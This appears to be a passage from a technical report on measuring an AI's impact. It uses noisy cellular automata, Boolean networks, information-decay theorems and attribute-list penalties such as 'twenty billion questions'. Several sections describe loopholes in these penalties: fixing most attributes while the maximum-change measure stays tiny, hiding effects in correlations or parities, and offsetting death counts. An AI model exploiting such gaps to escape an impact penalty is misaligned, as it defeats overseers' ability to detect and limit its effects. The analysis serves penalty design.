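Real systems also receive disturbances while they run. Suppose that after each update of rule 90, every cell flips with probability p, independently of the others. A flip j steps before the end affects the final cell in the same way as flipping a starting cell would in a run of j steps. Starting from j = 0, the number of cells whose flips would change the final cell is therefore 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4, 8 and so on. For a cell read at step 64, these numbers add up to 3⁶ = 729.

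Each of these terms reverses the outcome with probability p, so it multiplies the foreseeable effect by 1 − 2p. *Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise* (Marcovici, Sablik and Taati, 2017) uses this rule to analyse XOR automata of this kind. Even if the agent knows every starting cell, its foreseeable effect at step 64 is (1 − 2p)⁷²⁹. This is about 0.23 if p is 0.1%, and 4 in 10 million if p is 1%. The table, derived here, compares uncertainty about the starting cells with noise during the run.

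| Step | Starting cells that matter | Noise terms | Start 5% wrong, no noise | Start known, 0.1% noise | Start known, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 64 | 665 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.0000015 |
| 64 | 2 | 729 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.0000004 |
| 128 | 2 | 2,187 | 0.9 | 0.013 | below 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 256 | 2 | 6,561 | 0.9 | 0.000002 | below 10⁻⁵⁷ |

Noise during the process hides the agent's influence more reliably than uncertainty about the starting cells does. The number of noise terms rises at every step, whereas the number of starting cells that matter goes up and down. An agent can also measure the starting cells before it acts, but it can't measure noise that hasn't happened yet. Even in a deterministic world, predicting that noise would require knowing the exact state of everything that will disturb the system before the outcome.

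The effect also occurs in other automata. Taati (2021), in *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, proved a result about automata in which every arrangement of cells has at least one possible predecessor, including rule 90 and all reversible automata. If every cell in such an automaton is exposed to this sort of noise at every step, a block of n cells becomes practically indistinguishable from coin flips after a number of steps proportional to log n, whatever the starting state.

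The proof tracks entropy, which measures how random the cells are. Noise adds entropy at every step. The automaton moves it around but never removes it, so entropy builds up until the cells are as random as they can be. Taati compares this to a physical system in contact with a heat bath.

Taati's argument also shows how quickly a reversible machine with finitely many bits must lose information about its initial state. If each bit flips with probability p per step, the information left after each step is at most 1 − 2p times what it was before. With a million bits and p = 1%, less than a hundredth of a bit is left after about 910 steps. With a billion bits, it takes only about 340 steps more. Redundancy can delay the loss, but it requires many extra bits. Taati describes a construction by Dorit Aharonov and colleagues that protects a reversible computation of d steps by starting with 3^d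 copies of every input bit, or about 3.5 billion copies for 20 steps.

These results leave open whether someone looking at all the cells together could still detect the action. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*, studied this question for a single random bit that spreads through a triangular grid. Each layer has one more cell than the last, and every cell away from the edges is the XOR of two cells above it. The noise acts on the connections between cells rather than on the cells themselves. They proved that at any noise level, however low, even the best guess of the original bit from an entire layer becomes no better than a coin toss as the layers get deeper. The same is true with AND instead of XOR.

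Noise doesn't always erase the bit, though. Makur and colleagues had shown earlier that a randomly connected network can preserve it if each cell takes the majority of three or more inputs and the noise is low enough, because taking majorities corrects errors. This is much harder in a single row of cells. According to Marcovici and colleagues, the only known one-dimensional automaton that keeps information about its start under such noise is a complicated design by Peter Gács. The type of noise also matters. They report a proof by Maury Bramson and Claudia Neuhauser that a three-neighbour relative of rule 90 can keep such information when errors only go in one direction, for example from 1 to 0.

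### When a single flip spreads

Rule 90 applies the same special rule everywhere. Stuart Kauffman studied a more generic system, the random Boolean network, as a model of how genes switch each other on and off. The network has n nodes, each with the value +1 or −1. Each node has K inputs, chosen at random from all the nodes, and a rule that sets its next value based on theirs. Kauffman observed that when the rules are also random, a small change tends to die out if K is below 2 and to spread if K is above 2. Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau extended the result to rules that favour one value over the other.

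Shmulevich and Kauffman (2004) connected this threshold with influence in *Activities and Sensitivities in Boolean Network Models*. A rule's total influence is the sum of the influences of its inputs. A node is an input to K other nodes on average, and if it changes, each of those nodes changes with a probability equal to the influence of that input. So the average number of nodes that one changed node changes in the next step equals the average total influence of the rules. If this number is above 1, the change grows, and if it is below 1, the change dies out.

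Seshadhri, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2011) made the argument rigorous in *Influence and Dynamic Behavior in Random Boolean Networks*. They proved that if the average total influence is I, the expected number of changed nodes after t steps is Iᵗ, to within n^(−1/4). They also calculated the total influence of several kinds of rule, most of which appear in the table.

| Update rule with K inputs | Total influence | When a flip spreads |
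|---|---|---|
| Completely random | K/2 | K above 2 |
| Random, each entry +1 with probability p | 2Kp(1 − p) | when this is above 1 |
| Random, but one input can settle the result alone | (K + 1)/4 | K above 3 |
| Majority | 1 for K = 1 or 2, at least 1.5 for larger K | K above 2 |
| Parity | K | K above 1 |

When each node has four inputs, random rules double the number of changed nodes at each step. If 90% of the entries in the rules have the same value, the total influence falls from 2 to 0.72 and changes die out. Researchers who study gene regulation still use 1 as the threshold. *Attractors are less stable than their basins* calls networks ordered if their average total influence is below 1, critical if it is close to 1 and chaotic if it is above 1.

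The theorem covers only a short time, up to step log n / (4 log K) if all nodes have K inputs. For a million nodes with four inputs each, that is two steps. The proof works only while the routes along which a change spreads stay separate, and in a finite network they soon meet. Seshadhri and colleagues say it is an open question whether we can infer anything about the long run from early growth.

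In their simulations of networks where every node took the majority value of its ten inputs, with the threshold shifted very slightly to favour one value, a single flip spread at first and then died out. A plausible reason is that most nodes soon take the favoured value, and when nearly all the inputs agree, changing one of them no longer changes the majority. The total influence in the table is an average over random states, and a network may not stay in a random state.

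The threshold also depends on the size of an effect, not its direction. If every node takes the majority of three inputs, the total influence is 1.5 and a flip spreads, so the network is chaotic in the terminology of Boolean networks. But majority rules are monotone, and so is any chain of them, so the network has no butterfly effects in the sense used here.

This report calculates how one starting node affects a node it can reach by step ten, in a network so large that routes don't meet for ten steps. With majorities of three, the influence and the average effect are both 1 in 1,024. With random rules of four inputs, the influence also averages 1 in 1,024, but the average effect is typically only about 3 in a million. So we can't tell from counting changed nodes whether a penalty that compares forecasts would register the action.

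### Where the analogy with continuous chaos stops

A change in the physical world has to travel through space, whereas a change in a random network can jump to any other node. Seshadhri and colleagues compared a random network with four inputs per node to a square grid in which each node's inputs are its four neighbours. A flip spread quickly in both at first, but on the grid the number of changed nodes soon stopped growing. After 20 steps, a change on a grid can have reached at most 841 nodes, whereas doubling at every step would give about a million. Rule 90 has a total influence of 2, yet only 64 cells differ 63 steps after a flip.

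Continuous chaos isn't limited in this way, because an error grows exponentially in size rather than in the number of places it has reached. The position of the single ball in the pinball machine can be wrong by an atom's width or by a centimetre. In a Boolean network, the smallest possible difference between two states is a complete flip of one node. The network also has only 2ⁿ states, so if its rules are fixed it must eventually repeat itself.

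In *Stability of Boolean and continuous dynamics*, Ghanbarnejad and Klemm (2011) used simulations to test whether a Boolean network is a good guide to the continuous system it simplifies. They replaced each node with a quantity that varies continuously between 0 and 1. A node treats any input of at least ½ as "on", and after a delay it moves towards the value its Boolean rule prescribes. They then disturbed these systems either by flipping one node completely or by shifting all the nodes a little.

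As expected, complete flips usually died out when the average total influence was below 1 and spread when it was above 1. The small shifts usually died out in both cases, because each node acts as a switch. An input of 0.9 has the same effect as an input of 1, so a small error disappears unless it affects the timing of a switch. The small shifts persisted only when the average was close to 1, and this range narrowed as the networks got larger.

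Two nodes that copy each other show the difference. If both are on and one drops to 0.9, it soon returns to 1. If one is switched off completely, the two swap values forever. But while they are swapping, even a small shift leaves a permanent delay between them.

So a system with a total influence above 1 amplifies flips, but it does not necessarily amplify small disturbances. An AI causes both, a flip when it sends a message or doesn't, and a small disturbance when its processors warm the air. In a system of switches, the message may have consequences everywhere while the warmth has none. In the atmosphere, the warmth alone is enough to have consequences everywhere.

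## What lets one causal chain stay predictable

Someone who plants an oak can foresee that an oak will probably be standing there in fifty years, even though they can't foresee the weather then. Planting the oak also stirs the air, which may change countless other things in ways nobody can predict. Both effects pass through the same chaotic world, and the bit model helps explain why the oak's presence stays foreseeable.

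### Outcomes that keep a simple term

An agent's foreseeable effect comes from the terms of the outcome that contain its action, and uncertainty shrinks each of these terms by a factor of ρ for every other bit in it. The effect therefore stays foreseeable if at least one sizeable term contains the action and either few other bits or only bits the agent knows very well. A dictator's term contains no other bits, so uncertainty doesn't shrink it. If k bits decide the outcome, each term containing the action has at most k − 1 other bits, so the noisy influence is at least ρ^(2(k−1)) times the influence. For five bits and 5% errors this is 43%, however many other bits the world contains (derived here).

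The rest of the outcome can still be chaotic. Suppose an AI may build a house on an empty coast, and the outcome is whether a hurricane destroys a house there. Let P = +1 if the hurricane comes, and suppose P is the parity of a hundred details of today's air. Then

f = −½ + ½x₁ + ½P + ½x₁P.

Nobody can predict P, so the last two terms don't help a forecaster, but the term ½x₁ does. Building the house raises the probability of a destroyed house from 0 to 50%, so a penalty that compares forecasts is 0.5. If the AI's action instead redirected the hurricane through a butterfly effect, the outcome would be x₁P alone and the penalty would be almost zero. Chaos hides an effect when it determines the effect's direction, but when it determines only whether the effect occurs, the effect is smaller on average and still visible (derived here).

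Outcomes with both a stable and a sensitive part are partly predictable too. In an example from Benjamini and colleagues, the outcome is +1 if an open path crosses a percolation sheet and most cells are open. On a large sheet the two conditions are almost uncorrelated, so both hold about a quarter of the time. Given a record of the cells with 1% errors, the forecast probability of +1 is about 47% if most recorded cells are open and about 3% if most are closed (these figures were calculated for this report).

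### Quantities that chaos leaves alone

Applying a law of motion F repeatedly usually makes the outcome f a more complicated function of the starting state. But if the fact g that we read at the end satisfies g(F(x)) = g(x) for every state x, then f equals g after any number of steps. Physicists call such a g a conserved quantity.

Energy is the standard example. If a player strikes the first ball on a frictionless billiard table 1% harder, the balls have about 2% more energy in total. After a few dozen collisions, nobody can predict where any ball will be, but the total energy is still about 2% higher. An error in the player's estimate of the energy also stays the same size, because collisions amplify errors in angle but not in energy.

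The collisions also preserve the information about positions, since the motion is reversible. A measurement gives only the first few digits of each ball's position. Collisions mix these with the later, unknown digits, and afterwards the player knows a lot about how the early and late digits are related but almost nothing about the early digits by themselves. Similarly, someone who learns that two hidden coins match still can't say whether either shows heads. Collisions don't mix the player's knowledge of the energy with unknown digits in this way.

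The energy, volume and number of molecules of a gas in a sealed, insulated box are about all that anyone can forecast about it in the long run, and they are enough to calculate its temperature and pressure. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, thinks most human concepts similarly summarize the information that is relevant far away, as he explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but six numbers describe its position and orientation. Wentworth suggests that a robust theory of such summaries would give a robust measure of impact, because people care about effects on large-scale things and not about the movements of air molecules.

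A conserved quantity can still be too small to matter. Heat from an AI's processors adds energy to the atmosphere, and that energy doesn't disappear when the air moves. But a kilowatt-hour of heat, spread evenly through the atmosphere, would warm it by less than a quadrillionth of a degree (calculated here). The foreseeable effect of the heat is negligible, although the same heat might eventually redirect a hurricane.

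### The Telephone Theorem

Few quantities outside physics are exactly conserved, but Wentworth's Telephone Theorem describes what can still survive a long series of steps. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line.

The theorem treats the world as a series of layers, where earlier layers can affect later ones only through the layers between them. The layers could be the states of the world at successive times, or successive shells of air around a hot toaster. Information about the starting point can't increase from one layer to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. After that, each layer passes on almost all of the information that remains.

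If each step loses 1% of the remaining information, 37% is left after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. If the first step loses 1% and the percentage lost halves at each later step, about 98% remains, however many steps follow.

The result can depend on which direction the layers extend. The AXRP interview discusses a house with a directional antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons*. The whole episode is present in a cone of air leading away from the house, and almost none of it is present elsewhere. Similarly, the text of an AI's email arrives intact in one particular inbox.

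*Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, contains a formal proof of the theorem and criticises the progress and methods of Wentworth's wider programme. Two limits of the theorem matter for impact penalties.

The surviving information can be as complex as the system's full state. A machine that copies every bit of its state satisfies the theorem and loses nothing. So does the frictionless billiard table, if each layer is the exact state of all the balls, because every exact state determines the earlier ones. Information about the balls is lost only when the observer's description is rough or something outside disturbs them. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect short summaries, but later agreed that this claim was too strong.

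The theorem is also about infinitely many steps. A chain that loses 1% of its information per step still has 82% after twenty steps, which might be enough for an agent to influence an election. Wentworth agrees that the theory should cover finite systems, and has said that this was harder than expected. Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) proposed what might be a better foundation for the programme.

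Two agents can make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different hidden variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee that one agent's variables are a function of the other's. Such a guarantee would help designers define a coarse outcome in human terms for an AI that models the world differently.

The theorem also holds when people recover information that seemed lost. A listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it a week later, but the speaker's memory was part of the world's state all week and so belongs in every layer. Anyone looking for an action's lasting effects therefore has to include the memories and archives where those effects might be stored.

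### Chains and branching copies

For a finite chain, we can calculate how much of a signal is left. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, considered a memory that stores one bit by renewing it in every cycle, and gets it wrong each time with probability ε. After s cycles, the correlation between the stored bit and the original is

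(1 − 2ε)^s.

If each step has a 5% chance of flipping the bit, about 12% of the signal (0.9²⁰) is left after 20 steps. The last bit then matches the first only 56% of the time.

Such a chain is another parity, because the last bit is the first bit multiplied by twenty error bits (derived here). Forecasting the difference therefore gives an impact of 1, while comparing forecasts gives 0.12. The foreseeable effect halves about every seven steps at this error rate, and about every 350 steps at an error rate of 0.1%.

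Copying can preserve a signal that a single chain would lose. Suppose everyone who receives a bit passes it to b others, and each transmission flips it with probability ε. After n rounds there are bⁿ copies. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, proved that the best guess of the original bit from all these copies stays better than a coin toss, however large n becomes, if

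b(1 − 2ε)² > 1.

If the left side is below 1, the best guess becomes no better than a coin toss as n grows. The threshold is an error rate of about 14.6% with two branches and about 21.1% with three.

The correlation is squared because the observer has to detect the signal against random scatter. If we code the copies as +1 and −1 and add them up, the original bit shifts the total by about bⁿ(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. If the copies' errors were independent, the total would also vary randomly by about b^(n/2), the square root of the number of copies. The shift grows faster than this scatter exactly when b(1 − 2ε)² is above 1. Because the copies share ancestors, they also share some errors, so the observer never becomes certain, but the threshold is the same.

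The bounds of Evans and colleagues imply that the change is sharp. With two branches and 5% errors, the best guess is right at least 88% of the time at any depth. With 20% errors, 40 rounds produce more than a trillion copies, but the best guess from all of them is right at most 50.1% of the time. Evans and colleagues were surprised to find that a weighted vote among the copies has the same threshold as the best possible method. When every copy branches equally, this can be an ordinary majority vote.

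Quantities that vary continuously can behave differently. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, with an independent error of about 1 mm in each, then discards the old piece and does the same with each new one. After 100 generations, a single piece is typically about 10 mm away from the original length, but the average of all the pieces is off by only about 1 mm, however many generations there have been. There is no threshold because errors in length are added to the signal and don't shrink it. No step conserves the information perfectly, since each generation's average differs slightly from the last, but these differences shrink fast enough for the information to survive.

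### Repair by majority vote

A branching tree needs exponentially many copies because nobody compares them until the end. Comparing copies along the way corrects errors before they build up. Von Neumann studied a device that takes three copies of a bit and outputs the majority, but itself malfunctions with probability ε. If each copy is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

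ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Suppose ε is 5% and each copy starts with a 5% chance of being wrong. The error rate is 5.65% after one vote and 5.83% after two, and if every vote uses independent copies, it settles at about 5.9%. The table compares this with the two previous arrangements. Each entry is the probability of getting the original bit wrong, calculated from the formulas above and the bounds of Evans and colleagues.

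| Error rate per step | Single chain, 20 steps | Best guess from a two-way tree, any depth | Majority of three at every step, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | at most 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 44% | at most 12% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 48% | at most 21% | 11% |
| 15% | nearly 50% | tends to 50% | 31% |
| 17% | nearly 50% | tends to 50% | tends to 50% |

Repair fails once ε reaches 1/6, or about 16.7%. Suppose the copies' correlation with the original bit has fallen to a small number s. Taking a majority of three raises it to about 1.5s, and the device's errors then multiply that by 1 − 2ε. The correlation grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be below 1/6.

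Recursive majority also takes votes in groups of three, but it amplifies errors because its inputs are the votes of different people, who often disagree. Here, all three inputs are supposed to be the same bit, and the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are. An error rate of 1% per copy becomes about 0.03%, not counting the device's own mistakes. Whether a majority vote hides or preserves an effect depends on whether its inputs are copies of one another.

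Von Neumann considered the argument for 1/6 heuristic. The rigorous version, which covers arbitrary computations, needed an error rate below 0.73%. According to *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018), Hajek and Weller later proved that no kind of three-input gate allows reliable computation at an error rate of 1/6 or above. Their proof covers circuits in which each intermediate result feeds into only one later gate.

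In the randomly connected networks of Makur and colleagues, which start with a single copy of the bit, every connection flips its bit with probability ε. If each cell takes the majority of three inputs, the threshold for ε is again 1/6, or about 17%. Below it, the bit survives at any depth, even if the layers' width grows only as fast as the logarithm of the depth. A network with a million layers then needs layers only twice as wide as one with a thousand. Above the threshold, the bit disappears unless the width grows exponentially with depth. With five inputs per cell, the threshold rises to about 23%.

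Rules other than majority can also repair a bit in these networks. If each cell has two inputs and the layers alternate between AND and OR, the bit survives at error rates below about 8.9%. The random connections matter, since a regular grid of AND gates loses the bit at any noise level.

Repair requires extra components. Von Neumann's first construction roughly triples the number of components with every extra layer, which he called impractical. His alternative was to send each message over a large bundle of lines and pass the bundle through restoring stages, which take the majority value of three lines at a time. If these stages work perfectly and 20% of the lines start out wrong, about 10% are wrong after one stage, 3% after two and 0.3% after three.

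Von Neumann's design shuffles the lines before each stage, because lines that come from the same source share its errors. If three newspapers reprint the same mistaken agency report, a majority vote among them doesn't correct the mistake. Gács (1986) states more generally that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it.

### Genes, texts, laws and agents

Genes last because cells copy them with very few errors. A given letter of human DNA has roughly a one in a hundred million chance of changing in each generation. After a thousand generations, it is still the same about 99.999% of the time. Chance encounters may determine who inherits an altered gene, but if the family line survives, the alteration can remain readable for thousands of years. Biologists infer the traits of ancestors from those of living descendants using the branching trees that Evans and colleagues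 studied, with mutations as the errors.

Written records last for similar reasons. A text uses a small set of letters, so a reader who sees "electoin" can restore the word exactly. Nobody can tell just by looking at a piece of string that it is a millimetre too long. People can also compare independent copies of a text and correct one that differs from the rest.

This kind of repair removes some effects and preserves others (derived here). If an AI or a misprint changes one of three copies of a statute, and officials then correct each copy to match the majority, the change disappears. If the AI changes two copies in the same way, the officials will change the third to match them. An amendment that passes through the official procedure appears in every later copy, so an AI that helps to draft it can foresee that its wording will probably still be in the statute in fifty years if nobody repeals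 it. But the AI may be unable to foresee how the amended law will affect an election held then.

Agents can maintain things that don't repair themselves. A homeowner mends the roof after a storm and locks the door against thieves. Suppose disturbances have a 5% chance per step of flipping some fact about the world, and an agent checks it after each step and fixes 90% of the errors it finds. In the long run, the fact is wrong after about 0.55% of the checks. Without the agent, it would have a 44% chance of being wrong after 20 steps.

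If an AI chooses which of the two values such an agent should protect, its foreseeable effect on the fact is about 0.99 at any later time, as long as the agent keeps working and remembers its instructions (derived here). A penalty based on comparing forecasts would be almost the full amount, even if the surroundings were too chaotic for anyone to predict any of the disturbances.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth suggests thinking of agents as things that optimise what is far away from them, which they can do only through information that still reaches that far. An agent that stays to protect its work relies less on its surroundings to carry a signal intact, because it can measure the result after each noisy step and act again instead of sending one signal through twenty steps.

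## How the choice of outcome decides what a penalty sees

An AI can plant an oak that stands for fifty years and incur no impact penalty if nothing on the penalty's list of outcomes depends on trees. Designers have to choose both that list and how to combine changes in its entries into one number. Either choice can hide effects that the AI foresees perfectly.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein call their method "twenty billion questions". Each question asks for one attribute of the world, such as the night-time brightness at the South Pole or the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. Worlds with the same answers to every question form a cell. The AI estimates each cell's probability with itself on and with itself off, and R is the largest change in any cell's probability:

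R = max |P(cell given on) − P(cell given off)|.

Nobody has to care about the attributes, measure them or define them exactly. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as whatever signal arrives on a certain wire. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some attribute, and that every added attribute makes a loophole harder to find.

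Some attributes have to stay off the list. The AI's own electricity use would reveal whether it was on, though the whole county's use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The AI's answer to its task must also be left out, because a coherent answer is strong evidence that the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing only worlds with the same output message, which a random generator produces when the AI is off. The penalty then covers every route of influence except the message, which can still be dangerous.

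Armstrong treated the cells as entirely distinct so that if one attribute in a million reveals that an AI is misbehaving, the normal readings of all the others don't outweigh it. Taking the maximum over cells doesn't ensure this when the attributes are uncertain.

### When the largest change is tiny

Suppose the list has 100 independent yes-or-no attributes, each equally likely to be yes or no. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ cells then has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the AI fixes one attribute, half the cells become impossible and the other half become twice as likely. Each cell's probability changes by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so R is practically zero.

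R stays below 1% until the AI has fixed 94 of the 100 attributes. With a billion attributes of this kind, the AI could fix all but seven and still keep R below 1%, so a longer list makes the formula weaker (derived here). A designer could multiply R by 2¹⁰⁰ to compensate, but the penalty would then depend on the AI estimating probabilities to thirty decimal places.

Taking the maximum works much better when every listed attribute is nearly certain. If the world without the AI almost surely lies in one particular cell, then changing any attribute moves nearly all the probability out of that cell, and R is close to 1.

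Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work. One alternative is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the sizes of the changes in all the cells. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, calls it a probability shift and uses it to measure how much an action changes the future. When the AI fixes one of 100 attributes, each of the 2¹⁰⁰ cells changes by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the distance is ½.

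With a single yes-or-no outcome, the total variation distance equals the result of comparing forecasts. With a longer list, it is the largest result that comparing forecasts could give for any yes-or-no question about the listed attributes. It also limits how well anyone could detect the AI. Someone who sees all the attributes, and initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be on or off, can guess which it is with probability at most ½ plus half the distance.

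The distance can also be large when many small changes add up. Suppose the AI raises the probability of a yes for each of the 100 attributes from 50% to 55%. The expected number of yeses rises from 50 to 55, while the actual number typically varies by about 5 by chance, and the distance is about 0.38. With 10,000 attributes, the expected number rises by 500 but the chance variation is only about 50, so the distance is nearly 1. The table compares three measures for a list of 100 attributes (calculated here).

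| What the AI does | Largest change in any cell (R) | Largest change in any one attribute | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws all the attributes through a butterfly effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes one attribute | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moves each attribute from 50% to 55% | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Makes the number of yeses even, and leaves the rest to chance | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0 | 0.5 |
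| Fixes every attribute | nearly 1 | 0.5 | nearly 1 |

On a very long list, the total variation distance can become too sensitive. With twenty billion independent attributes, an AI reaches a distance of 0.38 by shifting the probability of each one by 0.00035 percentage points in a direction it knows, and ten times that shift brings the distance almost to its maximum. Real attributes overlap a great deal, so the list is effectively shorter. But an AI whose ordinary work slightly raises economic activity everywhere might still score about as badly as one that takes over the world.

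### Attributes that ignore small changes

Armstrong wanted attributes that respond chaotically to small changes and somewhat predictably to large ones. Attributes that are too easy to predict would stop the AI from acting. For example, if it could predict how a stock index would react to news of a successful AI project, it would count success as a large impact and choose to do nothing. Armstrong thought the index's volatility might be harder to predict than its level.

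Attributes of this kind do exist. Suppose the temperature in some city on a day next year varies by about 3 °C around the seasonal average, and the attribute is whether it is above that average. Warm air from the AI's processors may redraw the weather completely, but the forecast is 50% with or without it. If the AI warms the whole region by 3 °C, the forecast rises to 84%. (The example is derived here.)

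They can't be completely insensitive to small changes, though. Warming the region by 0.01 °C moves the forecast by about 0.13 percentage points. More generally, if a large change consists of m small steps and moves a forecast by Δ in total, at least one step must move it by Δ/m or more.

The steps can be very unequal. Suppose an AI sets the members of one tribe to +1, one at a time, in the tribes outcome with tribes of 16. Setting the first member moves the forecast by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. After fifteen members, the probability of +1 is about 75%, and setting the last member raises it to 100%. An attribute like this is far more sensitive to an action at the end of a plan than to the same kind of action early on.

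The change must be in a foreseeable direction as well as large. If an attribute is the parity of 100 details, an agent that sets 99 of them and leaves the last to chance has no foreseeable effect on it. A purely chaotic attribute therefore detects almost nothing. The temperature attribute would detect regional warming but not a coup. Armstrong's main worry was that designers might not find enough suitable attributes to cover all the ways an AI could misbehave. His formula adds another difficulty, because chaotic attributes make R smaller by spreading the probability over more cells.

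### Counting deaths and naming the dead

A larger version of Arbital's poison example shows how much depends on the wording of an attribute. Suppose an AI's factory releases a poison that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death this year for each of a million people. About 8,000 of them die in a normal year. The poison will add about 100 deaths, but nobody can identify its victims in advance, or even afterwards.

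If the deaths are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 89, so a rise of 100 shows in the forecast. The poison raises the probability that more than 8,050 people die from about 29% to 71%, and the total variation distance for the number of deaths is about 0.42. Asking only whether anyone died, or whether more than 10,000 people died, would not reveal the poison, because both answers are practically certain with or without it.

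We can compare the poison with a butterfly effect that changes who dies but not anyone's chance of dying. In the extreme case, it randomly redraws whether each person dies that year, with the same odds as before. These figures are this report's own calculations.

| Measure | Poison | Butterfly effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing forecasts, one person at a time | 0.0001 each | 0 |
| Comparing forecasts of the expected number of deaths | 100 | 0 |
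| Total variation distance for the number of deaths | 0.42 | 0 |
| Forecasting the difference in who dies | 100 people | about 15,900 people |
| Forecasting the difference in the number of deaths | 100 | about 100 |

A penalty that forecasts the difference in who dies penalizes the butterfly effect about 160 times as heavily as the poison. If it instead forecasts the difference in the number of deaths, the two actions get the same score, because two independent years typically differ by about 100 deaths anyway. A penalty that compares forecasts gives them different scores, as long as it compares forecasts of the total and not only forecasts for each person.

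The total variation distance also depends on how much the death toll varies for other reasons. If epidemics and heatwaves move the yearly total by another 240 deaths or so, the distance for the same poison falls from 0.42 to about 0.15. The distance measures how easily someone could detect the poison from the death toll, which is harder when the toll varies more. The difference in expected deaths remains 100 because the poison kills just as many people.

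Neither measure distinguishes killing from saving. A medicine that prevents 100 deaths changes the expected number of deaths as much as the poison does. Designers would want to allow some consequences of a cancer cure, and Arbital lists a falling death rate among them. But to allow it, designers have to specify which changes are good, something they had hoped an impact penalty would let them avoid. Counting deaths may also give the AI a reason to deliberately offset its effect on the count.

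### Effects that appear only in combination

Some effects don't change the forecast for any attribute on the list. If an AI secretly makes two fair coins always land the same way, each coin still has a 50% chance of heads. But their XOR, which was equally likely to be 0 or 1, is now always 0. The total variation distance between the coins' joint distributions with and without the AI's interference is ½.

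Such an effect can matter a lot. Suppose two parties have equal and independent chances of winning each chamber of a parliament. An AI arranges for the same party to win both chambers, without favouring either party. Each party's chance of winning each chamber is still 50%, but the probability of divided government falls from 50% to zero.

Expected totals can miss effects like this too. Suppose an AI ties together the fates of the million people in the poison example, so that everyone dies with probability 0.8% and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk is the same as before, and the expected number of deaths is still 8,000. The total variation distance for the number of deaths is nearly 1, because a total near 8,000 has become impossible. (Both examples are derived here.)

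A penalty could measure effects on pairs of attributes, but twenty billion attributes form about 2 × 10²⁰ pairs, and an AI could still hide an effect in groups of three. If it fixes the parity of k fair attributes, any k − 1 of them still look like independent coin flips. The total variation distance for the whole list covers every combination. Nobody can calculate it cell by cell for a long list, but we can get a lower bound from a program that guesses from the attributes whether the AI was on. If the AI is on in half the cases and the program is right 80% of the time, the distance is at least 0.6. If the program does no better than chance, the distance could still be large, because a better program might succeed.

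Combining attributes can also bring butterfly effects back into the penalty. In the breakfast example, if the list includes the capricious voter's vote but not his mood, the forecast for his vote is 50% after either breakfast. If it includes both, the distance between the two breakfasts is 1, because mood and vote match after apricots and differ after biscuits. The AI still cannot predict which candidate it is helping. For a parity of 101 bits, the effect reappears only if the list includes all hundred other bits. A list for a chaotic world should therefore describe later events without recording the fine details that determined them (derived here).

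### May a penalty leave out what nobody can foresee?

Comparing forecasts gives an impact of zero when an action is equally likely to push an outcome either way. Philosophers have debated whether people may treat their own actions this way, mostly in response to an argument by James Lenman against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out Lenman's argument. Many acts affect who is later born and, through those people, the rest of history. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever know which act is right, and we couldn't say whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we clearly can say this, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is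 false. In one of his stories, which Shiller quotes, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that the unknown effects of an action cancel out in expected value, but the actual effects don't. If an action has n later effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, their sum behaves like a random walk, and its size typically grows in proportion to √n. The expected values cancel because, for every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does.

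In the bit model, this is the difference between influence and average effect. If p₊ = p₋, the influence can be close to 1 while the average effect is zero (derived here).

Hayden Wilkinson uses a random walk to describe the choice between saving five people and saving one. Suppose a million later effects follow, each adding or removing the value of one life at random. Their net effect is typically about 1,000 lives in either direction, so saving the five leads to the better outcome only about 50.2% of the time (calculated here). The expected gain is still four lives. Wilkinson adds that this reasoning can fail in an infinite universe, where many methods of comparing outcomes can't rank them, which leaves no expected values to compare.

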